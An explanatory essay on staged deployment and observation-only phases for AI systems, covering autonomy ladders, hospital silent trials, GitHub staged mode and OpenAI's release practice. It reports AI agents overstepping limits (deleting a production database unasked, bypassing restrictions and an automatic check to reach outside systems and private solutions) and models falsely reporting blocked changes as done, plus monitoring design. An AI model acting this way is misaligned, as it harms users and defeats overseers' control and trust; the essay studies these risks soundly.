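# Staged deployment and observation-only phases: holding AI systems back from acting until they are understood

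## What it means to hold an AI system back from acting

Staged deployment means giving an AI system authority in steps. The people responsible for the system let it do little at first, watch how it behaves, and let it do more as evidence builds up. In the most cautious version, the system first runs on real cases without acting, and someone records what it would have done while the work goes on as if it were absent.

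Much of the current interest concerns agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, such as by running code or sending messages, rather than only answering in text. According to *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, people can ignore, correct or discard a text, but an action may have exposed data or created a debt before anyone looks at it.

One example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names refund approval as a job that suits an agent because it calls for judgement and has many exceptions. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade such agents, lists rules for the job. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the policy for that item and confirm eligibility before any money moves. It must then refund exactly the authorised amount, or pass the case to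 a person if the customer does not qualify. Looking up an order costs the shop nothing, but the shop loses money if the agent pays the wrong person.

### Capability and permission

A new cashier may know how to issue a refund and still need the manager's approval. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same distinction to AI systems at ExxonMobil, where they work. They give each system one rating for what it can technically do and another for what the company allows it to do, given the possible damage, whether an action can be reversed and who would answer for a mistake. The permission rating cannot exceed the capability rating, but the company may set it as low as it chooses.

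ExxonMobil gives two of its systems less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data and could repair them unsupervised, but a person must approve the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data systems downstream. The other helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil restricts it to advice because nobody can undo the choice of wrongly sized equipment once it is down a well. The company can later raise or lower either system's autonomy without rating its capability again.

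Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as something designers choose. They define it as how far an agent operates without its user, and distinguish it from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools can reach. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that designers cannot set the two independently, and that the tools should be narrower when a person has fewer chances to correct errors. So the shop has to decide both whether a person approves each refund and what its refund agent's payment tool will accept. If the tool rejects any amount over $500, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

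In ordinary use, too, people seem to give AI models less autonomy than the models can handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that even the longest stretches of unattended work in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted around 42 minutes in early 2026. The evaluator METR had estimated that one of the models then available could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concluded that users were giving models less autonomy than they could handle, even though, as it points out, the first figure measures running time and the second measures human effort.

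### Authority and access

Staged authority gradually widens what a system may do, from reporting to proposing to acting, while staged access widens who may use it, from a test group to partners to the public. Companies often widen both at once, which makes them easy to confuse. A shop that gives its refund agent full control of payments, but only for 1% of customers, is using staged access. If the agent drafts refunds for every customer and staff send them, the shop is using staged authority.

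Restricting access to an AI system limits how many people a fault can affect, and restricting the system's authority limits what the fault can do to each of them. Some faults can do serious harm even if they reach only one customer, as a small software company found in April 2026.

### Why the restriction falls on action

A coding agent working on a routine task deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses, and what seemed at the time to be all the backups, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that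 was valid for the whole account, and used it to call the delete command directly through the programming interface. The deletion ran immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard would have delayed it for 48 hours, during which a person could cancel it. Railway recovered the data and now delays deletions by 48 hours on both routes.

The agent had the capability and, through the token, the technical permission, but there was no delay between the command and the loss. Safin and Balta point out that an action's reversibility does not depend on who approves it. A manager's signature does not make a payment easier to get back. They class payments with final submissions and changes to official records, as actions that are hard to undo. Designers can sometimes change an action's class by putting a draft or pending stage before the final step, and Railway's 48 hours amount to such a stage. A shop could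 hold every refund overnight. Its customers would wait a day longer, but a clerk could cancel any bad refunds in the morning.

Speed is the other reason. No reviewer can step into a nine-second sequence, and people can't keep up with slower work either once it has enough steps. Anthropic estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation it offered is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, a company could reserve its closest review for a very small share of what an agent does. But it would have to identify that share correctly, and Anthropic's own sorting relied on a model's judgement of a sample in which nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

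### A refund agent on the ladder

Engineers have drawn up scales of this kind for decades, some with more than the four levels that are enough for refunds. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) briefly traces their history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, through the levels of driving automation, to the five roles that Feng and colleagues give an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

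At the lowest level, the agent only reports. It reads the request, the order and the policy, and writes down whether the customer qualifies and for how much, while staff deal with the request as they always have. The danger is that someone believes a bad report. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models in simulated companies and planted false statements in the records. In one task, a customer's comment on a support ticket says that the company has already approved a 20% credit, while the staff's own entry says that it has not. In another, chat messages say that a ticket has been reopened when the ticket system shows it as solved; 16 of the 19 models reported the wrong status, in 47 of 57 runs. An agent that mistakes a customer's claim for a company decision will cost the company money once it can act, so it is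 better to find this out while staff still handle the requests. This stage shows the shop how well the agent reads records and applies the policy, but not yet how it writes to customers or uses the payment system.

At the next stage, the agent fills in the refund form and drafts the reply, and a clerk edits, sends or discards them. Drafts reveal new kinds of error. In a test conversation in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent began a suitable reply but then mentioned the internal notes on the customer's past refunds. Sadon and colleagues blocked and recorded every change an agent attempted, and found a violation in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the system refused a change and the model then wrote to the customer that the change had gone through.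 In a shop, such a message would announce a refund that nobody had paid. A clerk who checks only the amount can also miss a fault in the steps that led to it, such as a skipped identity check.

Clerks' responses to the drafts are somewhat noisy evidence of the drafts' quality. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system at the company T-Tech that went through similar stages. Staff accepted 92% of its proposals to transfer a chat but only 51% of the messages it wrote. However, 37% of all rejections were due to personal preference or optional steps, so a rejected draft isn't always wrong.

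With approval, the agent acts by calling the payment tool itself, and the call waits until a clerk says yes. The clerk only has to click a button, and pays less attention as a result. The clearest figures come from coding, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced a change that removes most such prompts. Users had been approving 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and weren't risking their own projects, so a clerk with real money at stake may do better. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, which suggests that people do read requests when the decision is large enough.

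At this stage, the shop can learn how the agent handles live tools, including ones that fail, and how carefully its clerks review refunds. An approval rate near 100% could mean that the agent is excellent or that the clerks are inattentive. The shop can tell which by occasionally inserting a bad refund, with the payment disabled, and seeing who catches it.

At the highest level of autonomy, the agent acts alone within limits. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript in which a support agent with authority to refund up to $500 encounters a charge of $899 and, as intended, opens a ticket for a billing administrator. A limit on each refund does not by itself prevent two refunds of $450, or a thousand wrong ones of $40, and without a clerk reviewing each refund, such errors can accumulate before anyone notices the total.

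A company can partly test a new limit on an AI agent by applying it to old records. In a simulation in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a refund agent working through 200 requests proposed 847 actions. The control software allowed 423, blocked 312 and sent 112 to a person. Raising the limit from $500 to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the blocked actions. This count doesn't show whether those customers deserved refunds, so someone would have to read the cases to judge that.

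T-Tech's system reached this rung for part of its work. It completed 45% of support sessions without a person, and staff time per customer fell from 227 seconds to 139 with no significant change in the quality of the outcome. The system can also move back down. When a warning measure trips for one type of issue, the software stops acting alone on that type and returns to making proposals, which engineers call a rollback.

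### Watching, signals and stated limits

A ladder of stages needs three practices to work as a method. The first is an observation-only phase, in which a system runs on real inputs but its outputs change nothing outside the test. For example, a shop can hide the refund agent's reports from the clerks, much as hospitals running silent trials hide a system's predictions from those who treat the patients. The second is an escalation signal, an observation named in advance that triggers a set response: more authority, less authority, a pause or a referral to a person. The third is a written statement of what the evidence does not yet show.

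Suppose the shop watches its agent for a month and finds that it agrees with the clerks in 96 cases out of 100. If nobody said beforehand what figure would be good enough, cautious staff can keep asking for another month, or impatient staff can end the trial on a good day. The shop needs a gate, a decision point between two rungs with the evidence required to pass it, which companies may write into policy as a threshold. Say the gate was 95% agreement over a thousand cases, and the agent passes. If 980 of those cases were for less than $100 and no one tried to cheat, the result supports letting the agent draft small, routine refunds, but not trusting it with all refunds. Unless the shop records that limit next to the result, the next manager will probably read the pass as covering everything.

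An organization that has never observed its agent can only guess where to set the signals, and a list of unknowns doesn't affect decisions unless someone connects it to a gate. Borovkov and colleagues used the record of what staff had accepted to set the confidence level at which their system may act. They adjusted that level in live use while a person still reviewed the end of each session. They state that their results cover low-risk actions in one company's software, and they warn that quality can decline in rare kinds of cases without showing in the averages.

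People disagree about how much to hold AI systems back from acting, and which systems to hold back. Some want a system to observe before it acts, while others think limited real use reveals things that observation cannot. Some want systems that are designed to hold back, and others argue that delaying public release can itself add to the risk.

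## The case for watching before acting

Those who want an AI system to watch before it acts argue that this limits the harm from its mistakes. Every new system makes some mistakes that its builders did not foresee, and some of these appear only on real cases. If the outputs are only logged, a mistake wastes the time of the person who reads the log, but once the system has authority to act, the same mistake can harm a patient or a customer. On this view, the first run on live inputs should change nothing, and the people in charge should let the system act only if that run gives them good reason to.

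Hospitals have the most developed version of this practice, and researchers there tend to describe it as a duty. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) argue in *The silent trial* that researchers who bring AI into care have an ethical obligation to test it first where the risk to patients is minimal. The silent trial is the second of their three stages, after model development on old records and before a clinical study in which the model's predictions can influence treatment.

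Hospitals already hold years of old records with the outcomes filled in. Defenders of silent trials use these records too, but think that such tests overstate how well a model will work on new patients. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, give several reasons. Patients change over time, and researchers' data may have passed through different software from the data on the ward. Old records also contain some entries that did not exist when the model would have needed them. If a clerk adds a diagnosis code after discharge, for example, the archive may show it beside the admission notes, and a model can learn to rely on it. Hospitals also differ, and the bioethicist Melissa McCradden, a co-author of several of the studies below, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in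 another.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after the development stage and found that strong results on old or in-house data often did not persist in new settings. There were exceptions, including one model whose outputs were withheld from clinicians and whose performance held steady as conditions changed. Eighteen studies is a small number, and researchers who look for fragile models probably find more of them than a random sample of hospital tools would contain.

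### How a silent trial runs

A silent trial tests a frozen model, one that nobody changes until the trial ends. If the developers improved it in the third month, the results would combine the performance of two models, and the hospital would be planning to use only one of them.

Someone then has to connect the model to live data, which can take a lot of engineering. Campanella and colleagues built STEP to do this in pathology, where models analyse scanned tissue slides. They ran it at two institutions in New York and one in Munich, with a model that predicts from a routinely stained slide whether a lung tumour carries a mutation in the EGFR gene. On a fixed schedule, the software searches the hospital's systems for new eligible cases, sends each slide to the model once, and records the score and the model's version. The hospital can later add outside information, such as a laboratory result,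 to that record.

The software also records what went wrong along the way. The search may overlook an eligible patient, the slide may be unavailable, or the answer may arrive after the doctors have had to decide. Each failure leaves a doctor without a usable answer, even if the model is accurate, and a test on old records can easily miss it.

Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long a child will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model ran on all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services in the first half of 2024. It made each prediction on admission, and the hospital stored it where clinicians couldn't see it. The researchers then scored the predictions month by month against the actual stays.

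Permission for a silent trial is easier to get because the trial does not change patients' care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool in Britain's National Health Service whose outputs staff reviewed only afterwards, on anonymised data. Local governance teams could approve the project as a service evaluation. The findings informed the tool's settings and its safety case, a written argument that the tool is safe enough to use.

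Hiding the predictions also protects the comparison with outcomes. When doctors act on a model's warnings, some of the predicted events never happen, and a model that works well appears to be getting worse. El Arab and colleagues describe a study of this effect. If the warnings are hidden, nobody can act on them, so the outcomes remain a fair test of the model.

The researchers also choose a threshold before they start. Most of these models produce a score, and someone must decide how high it has to be to count as a warning. A lower threshold catches a larger share of the sick patients (sensitivity) but clears a smaller share of the healthy ones (specificity). If the researchers chose after seeing the results, they could pick the threshold that makes the model look best. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list choosing a threshold as one use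 of a silent trial. That is reasonable, but a hospital that picks its threshold from one batch of silent data needs another batch to test it.

Once the outcomes are known, the researchers compare them with the model's predictions. If the model has fallen short, they look for the cause, fix it and run a second silent trial on patients whose data were not used in the fix.

### The infant kidney study

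Kwong and colleagues went through this whole sequence at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children with infants who had hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney when urine does not drain properly. It often resolves by itself, but some children need surgery. To find out which, doctors repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may order a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The team's neural network used two ultrasound images of a kidney to estimate the probability of an obstruction that would need surgery. If it worked, some children could avoid the invasive tests and others could have their operation sooner.

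The team had developed the network on images of 1,643 kidneys from 294 children and set aside a random fifth for testing. On that fifth, the network reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.90. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

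The clinicians had agreed to aim for 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful. At the resulting threshold, the network caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys in the test and correctly cleared 69% of the others. Only about one kidney in nine was obstructed, so there were two or three false alarms for each true one. Doctors can probably accept that in a tool that prompts a closer look but is not used to decide on surgery.

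The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys. The clinical team treated the children as usual, while a separate research team recorded the network's predictions from the images taken at each visit. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the agreed threshold, the network flagged every kidney, including the 387 that were not obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%. A hospital that counted only missed obstructions would not have detected the problem.

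A new threshold could not have fixed this. If all the scores had moved up together, the obstructed kidneys would still have ranked above the others, and the AUROC would have stayed near 0.90. Instead it was 0.50, which means the network could no longer distinguish the two groups.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old against 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% against 36%. And the new images looked different, even after the same processing. The researchers first gave the network the child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, which barely improved the AUROC. Then they found that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Applying the original processing steps to the new images didn't help either, but saving the processed images as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.84 for the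 network that used images alone and 0.85 for the one that also used age and side. JPEG compression discards some fine detail that PNG keeps, so the network had probably learned to depend on a texture that the new files lacked.

Those figures were not an independent test, because the team had used the same 523 kidneys to find the repair. The team then retrained the network on the old and new images together and tested it on a second silent set. Age and side had been the medically plausible explanations, but the network did just as well without them, with an AUROC of 0.92 using images alone and 0.91 with age and side added.

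The researchers used the silent period to look at more than accuracy. They broke the final model's results down by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found sensitivity above 90% in every group. Specificity varied much more but stayed above 50%. Each prediction took less than a minute. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. The others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The team used these answers when designing the screen doctors would see.

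A sceptic could fairly say that this was a file-handling bug, and that a dozen fresh images would have exposed it. A log in which every kidney comes out as obstructed looks wrong before any outcome is known, and in live use the doctors would soon have noticed too. But running those images from the clinic through the model, with no effect on care, is already a small silent trial. How long to continue after that is a separate question. A busy clinic would have found a milder fault, such as one that doubled the false alarms, much harder to spot.

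The study has another weakness, which Kwong and colleagues acknowledge. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child went on to have surgery, and that decision depends partly on the surgeon and the family. So the network was in effect predicting what surgeons would do. This makes the blinding more important. If seeing a high score had led surgeons to operate, the operation would have been counted as evidence that the score was right.

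### When the records hold no right answer

In the kidney study, the researchers could look up whether a child had an operation. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern et al., 2022) sets out a silent trial protocol for a harder problem at the same hospital. The model reads the signals from bedside monitors in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit and estimates each child's risk of deteriorating. No record contains the true risk. The developers had trained the model on cardiac arrests as a stand-in, but children deteriorate in many other ways. And if the staff notice a problem and prevent the arrest, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

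The protocol therefore collects human judgements without letting them affect the child's treatment. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but have no direct responsibility for patients while they take part. A trainee goes to a bed, scans a code, assesses the child and enters a level of risk on a tablet. The tablet shows the model's estimates, as a line over time, only after the trainee has entered that level. The trainee then drags the latest point to where they think it should be, and can write down why.

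The order of these steps matters because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. The first entry gives the researchers a human estimate that the model has not influenced. They can also compare it with the trainee's second estimate to measure how much the model's prediction changes a clinician's judgment, which they could not learn if the predictions stayed hidden from everyone.

The team planned to run the trial for six months. With about 200 new patients a month, it could cover up to 1,200 children and perhaps catch some rare events. The team also planned to log system failures and report results separately by age group and by the patient's first language. In a speed test of the data pipeline, the median delay was under five seconds, but the slowest tenth of messages took more than a minute. A unit that wants to act on warnings within seconds would need to know about those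 delays in advance. The paper is a protocol without trial results, so it cannot show whether the trainees' corrections would improve the model.

The hospital's ethics board did not require consent from each patient, partly because the trial would not alter their care. The same reasoning justifies hiding the model's predictions from staff, even though this withholds a useful warning when the model is right about a child and the staff are wrong. Nobody yet knows whether the model is reliable, and the child gets the same care as he or she would have had without it. This justification weakens as evidence in the model's favour builds up, and a hospital that keeps watching for too long eventually withholds something that works.

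### How far the practice has spread by 2026

The rationale for silent trials is simple, but few have been published. Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University, McCradden and colleagues searched three databases for silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Their paper in *Nature Health*, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, reports that 75 of the 891 articles they found met their criteria. Hospitals have probably run many more silent trials without writing them up.

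The 75 trials varied widely in terminology, purpose and reported results. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical ground truth, meaning the patient's actual condition as established in the clinic where the model ran. Without that check, an accuracy figure may show only how well the model agrees with a convenient database entry. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Tikhomirov told Adelaide University that some trials relied on measures with no clinical use and that others gave no details of the model's clinical performance.

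McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international project that aims to supply the missing guidance. Under its approach, silent trials would cover local fairness and patients' views as well as accuracy. Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine*, a notice for one of McCradden's talks, mentions a toolkit for hospitals and a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers rounds of questions to try to reach agreement. McCradden would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine.

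A mandate would be expensive for some hospitals. Kwong and colleagues say that a silent trial needs enough patients, researchers with AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure the money. El Arab and colleagues found that hospitals differ a lot in their capacity to evaluate and monitor AI. Shared software such as STEP could reduce the cost, but each hospital would still have to build and check its own data connections. Much of the published case for silent trials also comes from one network of researchers, though hospitals elsewhere have adopted the method. McCradden, for example, co-authored the kidney study, the intensive-care protocol, the CANAIRI commentary and the scoping review.

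Some newer guidance makes the silent stage part of a longer sequence. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for fairness checks across patient groups at this stage, as well as tests on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before anyone applies to move on. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which a model must pass a silent period before doctors see its results and returns to silent mode for another validation if it later breaches a monitoring limit. If that does not resolve the problem, the hospital rolls the model back.

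The strongest argument for local checks may be that the products come with so little evidence. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched public registries for trials linked to all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Three devices had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

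Most of the devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. The earlier product may have had little clinical testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, used at more than half of US hospitals, as a warning. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

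The count of three may miss tests that manufacturers never registered or published, and the researchers did not compare AI with other medical devices, which may have similar gaps. More silent trials would not raise the number, because a trial that leaves care unchanged cannot show that patients do better. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that such a trial cannot directly establish savings in doctors' time either. The study does support the narrower claim that a hospital can learn little from official authorisation about how a tool will perform on its own patients. The hospital therefore has good reason to check for itself before anyone relies on the tool.

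### From hospital wards to software agents

Engineers use much the same method, called shadow mode. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for systems that learn to control equipment such as telecommunications networks. The new controller receives the same live data as the old one and logs what it would have done, while the old one stays in control. Shadow mode comes after tests on held-out scenarios, in simulators and on replayed data, and before a limited release in which the new controller handles a small part of the real traffic.

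AI agents complicate this, because an agent's output is often a change to somebody's records. GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code, offers Agentic Workflows, in which an AI agent follows written instructions to do tasks such as sorting bug reports or proposing changes to code. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes how to give such an agent more autonomy step by step. At first, the agent only reports. It then runs in "staged mode", which shows the changes it would make. If the team needs more assurance, it adds a step called shadow evaluation. Finally, the agent writes directly to the live system.

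In staged mode, the agent runs in full on a real event, such as a new bug report, but the software skips every write and displays a preview instead. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview includes every field the agent filled in, including the labels and the person it would assign. A team can also stage one kind of action at a time, for example by letting the agent post comments while its code changes remain previews.

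This works because the agent itself can't write to the live system. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes an agent that has read-only access and submits requests, which a separate program with its own permissions carries out. In staged mode, that program prints each request instead of carrying it out, so the live system doesn't change.

GitHub considers a preview enough when the main worry is the quality of the agent's decisions. But a preview can't show whether the write itself will work. Two runs might act on the same item at once, the agent might create duplicates, or a permission might fail when it tries to write to another team's code. For these cases, GitHub recommends shadow evaluation, where the agent makes real changes to a copy that nobody depends on. The name is confusing because elsewhere "shadow mode" means that the system changes nothing. Staged mode is closer to the hospital's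 silent trial.

A shop might need both previews and a test account for its refund agent. If a customer asks for the same refund by email and again by chat, the agent may produce two previews, each with the right name and amount. A clerk who reads them an hour apart would find nothing wrong with either. If the agent makes real calls to the payment tool using a test account, the shop finds out whether the system rejects the second payment or sends the money twice.

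GitHub also has rules for keeping the evidence reliable. A team that wants to compare predictions with results should save each prediction when the agent makes it, rather than reconstruct it from logs. Real events and the later decisions of trusted people count as the truth, regardless of what the test copy contains. The team should also record who made each correction, because another program may have edited the agent's work for reasons unrelated to its quality.

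The scheme is looser than a hospital trial. The people who judge the agent see its proposals, so a maintainer who reads the suggested label before thinking about the bug report may go along with it. GitHub also recommends running the agent, reviewing the preview and adjusting the instructions until the output looks correct, with no threshold set beforehand and no final test on fresh cases. By that standard, the kidney team could have stopped at 0.85, which it reached on the same images it had used to find the repair. This is probably good enough for bug reports, since a person can remove a wrong label in seconds. A shop whose agent pays out money could tighten the routine with little extra work. Clerks would write down their own decisions before opening the preview, and the shop would set aside the last few hundred requests for a final test once the instructions had stopped changing.

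## The case for learning from limited real use

A shop that only previews its refund agent's decisions learns how the agent performs while clerks still decide every case. Once the agent starts issuing refunds, some customers will work out what evidence it accepts. If it accepts a photograph of a crushed parcel as proof of damage, word may get around, and the shop may receive far more of these photographs than its clerks did. Months of previews would not have revealed this, because customers had no reason to study how the agent made decisions.

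People who favour limited real use expect surprises like this from most new systems, and think no fixed set of tests can catch them all. Testers look for the failures they can imagine, which tend to be those of the previous system. An agent also reacts to the results of its own actions, so if the software skips the agent's first write, everything the agent does afterwards may differ from what it would have done on a live system. On this view, real use should begin early, with few users, close monitoring and a way to roll back. Monitoring matters as much as small scale, because a company that releases a system to 1% of its customers can't learn from a fault if it never looks at the results, even though fewer people are harmed.

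Defenders of silent trials also accept a limited release before full use. They disagree with advocates of learning from limited real use about how early that release should come and how much anyone can find out beforehand.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried an early form of the idea in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continues a passage of text. The company had built it in four sizes, and feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released them in stages. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion,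 in November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had at first withheld the full model and adopted the term "staged release" in May. Some researchers thought the caution was wise, while others called it a publicity stunt.

The company used the nine months for research, some of it by outside partners with access to the unreleased models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the models' text. The medium model scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. Staff also watched online forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion of it, mostly by people with little technical skill,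 and no sign that anyone was building a tool. Solaiman and colleagues admit that such monitoring could easily miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

The weak point of GPT-2's staged release was the criterion for moving to the next stage. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't say what sort of finding would be enough. By November, partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI released the full model anyway, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That may well have been the right decision, but because OpenAI had set no limit in advance, outsiders cannot tell how bad the findings would have had to be to stop the release.

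OpenAI also could not undo any of the steps, because anyone could download and keep the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. What the company learned from one size could affect only its decision about the next. Even that decision mattered less over time, because by August more than five other groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as long as the weights stay there. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion that way in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

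### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI later turned the practice into a principle it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and using what happens with each one to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that could do intellectual work as well as people do, to arrive suddenly. It could then learn little about that system from earlier ones, and the best preparation would be to practise extreme caution on them. OpenAI now says this is why it treated GPT-2 as it did. It has since come to expect a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that problems with one model help it anticipate problems with the next. It concludes that if systems develop this way, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

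Experience with earlier models may give false confidence if a new model differs from them in some important way. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says it may one day have to restrict a very risky model to trusted users, or release only the tools the model has built.

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this account of the company's history after he had left. Fortune (2025) reports his complaint that it pushes OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was questioning where the burden of proof should lie. Anyone who believes that companies learn best from real use can always find a reason to begin it, and the doctrine by itself does not specify how much a company should know before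 anyone uses a model. OpenAI has a separate policy for that, the *Preparedness Framework*, under which a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability may not be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

By late 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on what happens before a model's public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out three stages. During research, the model stays in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The second stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model, with alignment tests and close monitoring. The third is release to outside users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from 3 December, covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses the limits of each. The first real users of a new model are therefore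 now the company's own staff, and the best evidence for the doctrine comes from that stage.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on one problem for a very long time. The model had already disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. When OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

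Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had found a method that did markedly better. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside systems. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

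In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain them. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model bypassed the check. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its recorded reasoning.

OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. A long-running model can take many steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved. In a simple case, two refunds of $450 each fall under a $500 limit but together exceed it. When a model takes thousands of steps over several days, the connection between them is much harder for a reviewer to see.

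OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the failures into new tests, meant to resemble real work in length and in the kinds of problems the model met. It also found that its models became worse at retaining their instructions during long runs, and trained this one to retain them. It built a monitor that checks the full sequence of the model's actions so far for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or by OpenAI. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done in a long session.

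### What the replay showed

OpenAI checked the new safeguards using replay, which means running a model again on recorded real tasks. It took a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved, recreated their environments as closely as it could, and ran the model on them with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity.

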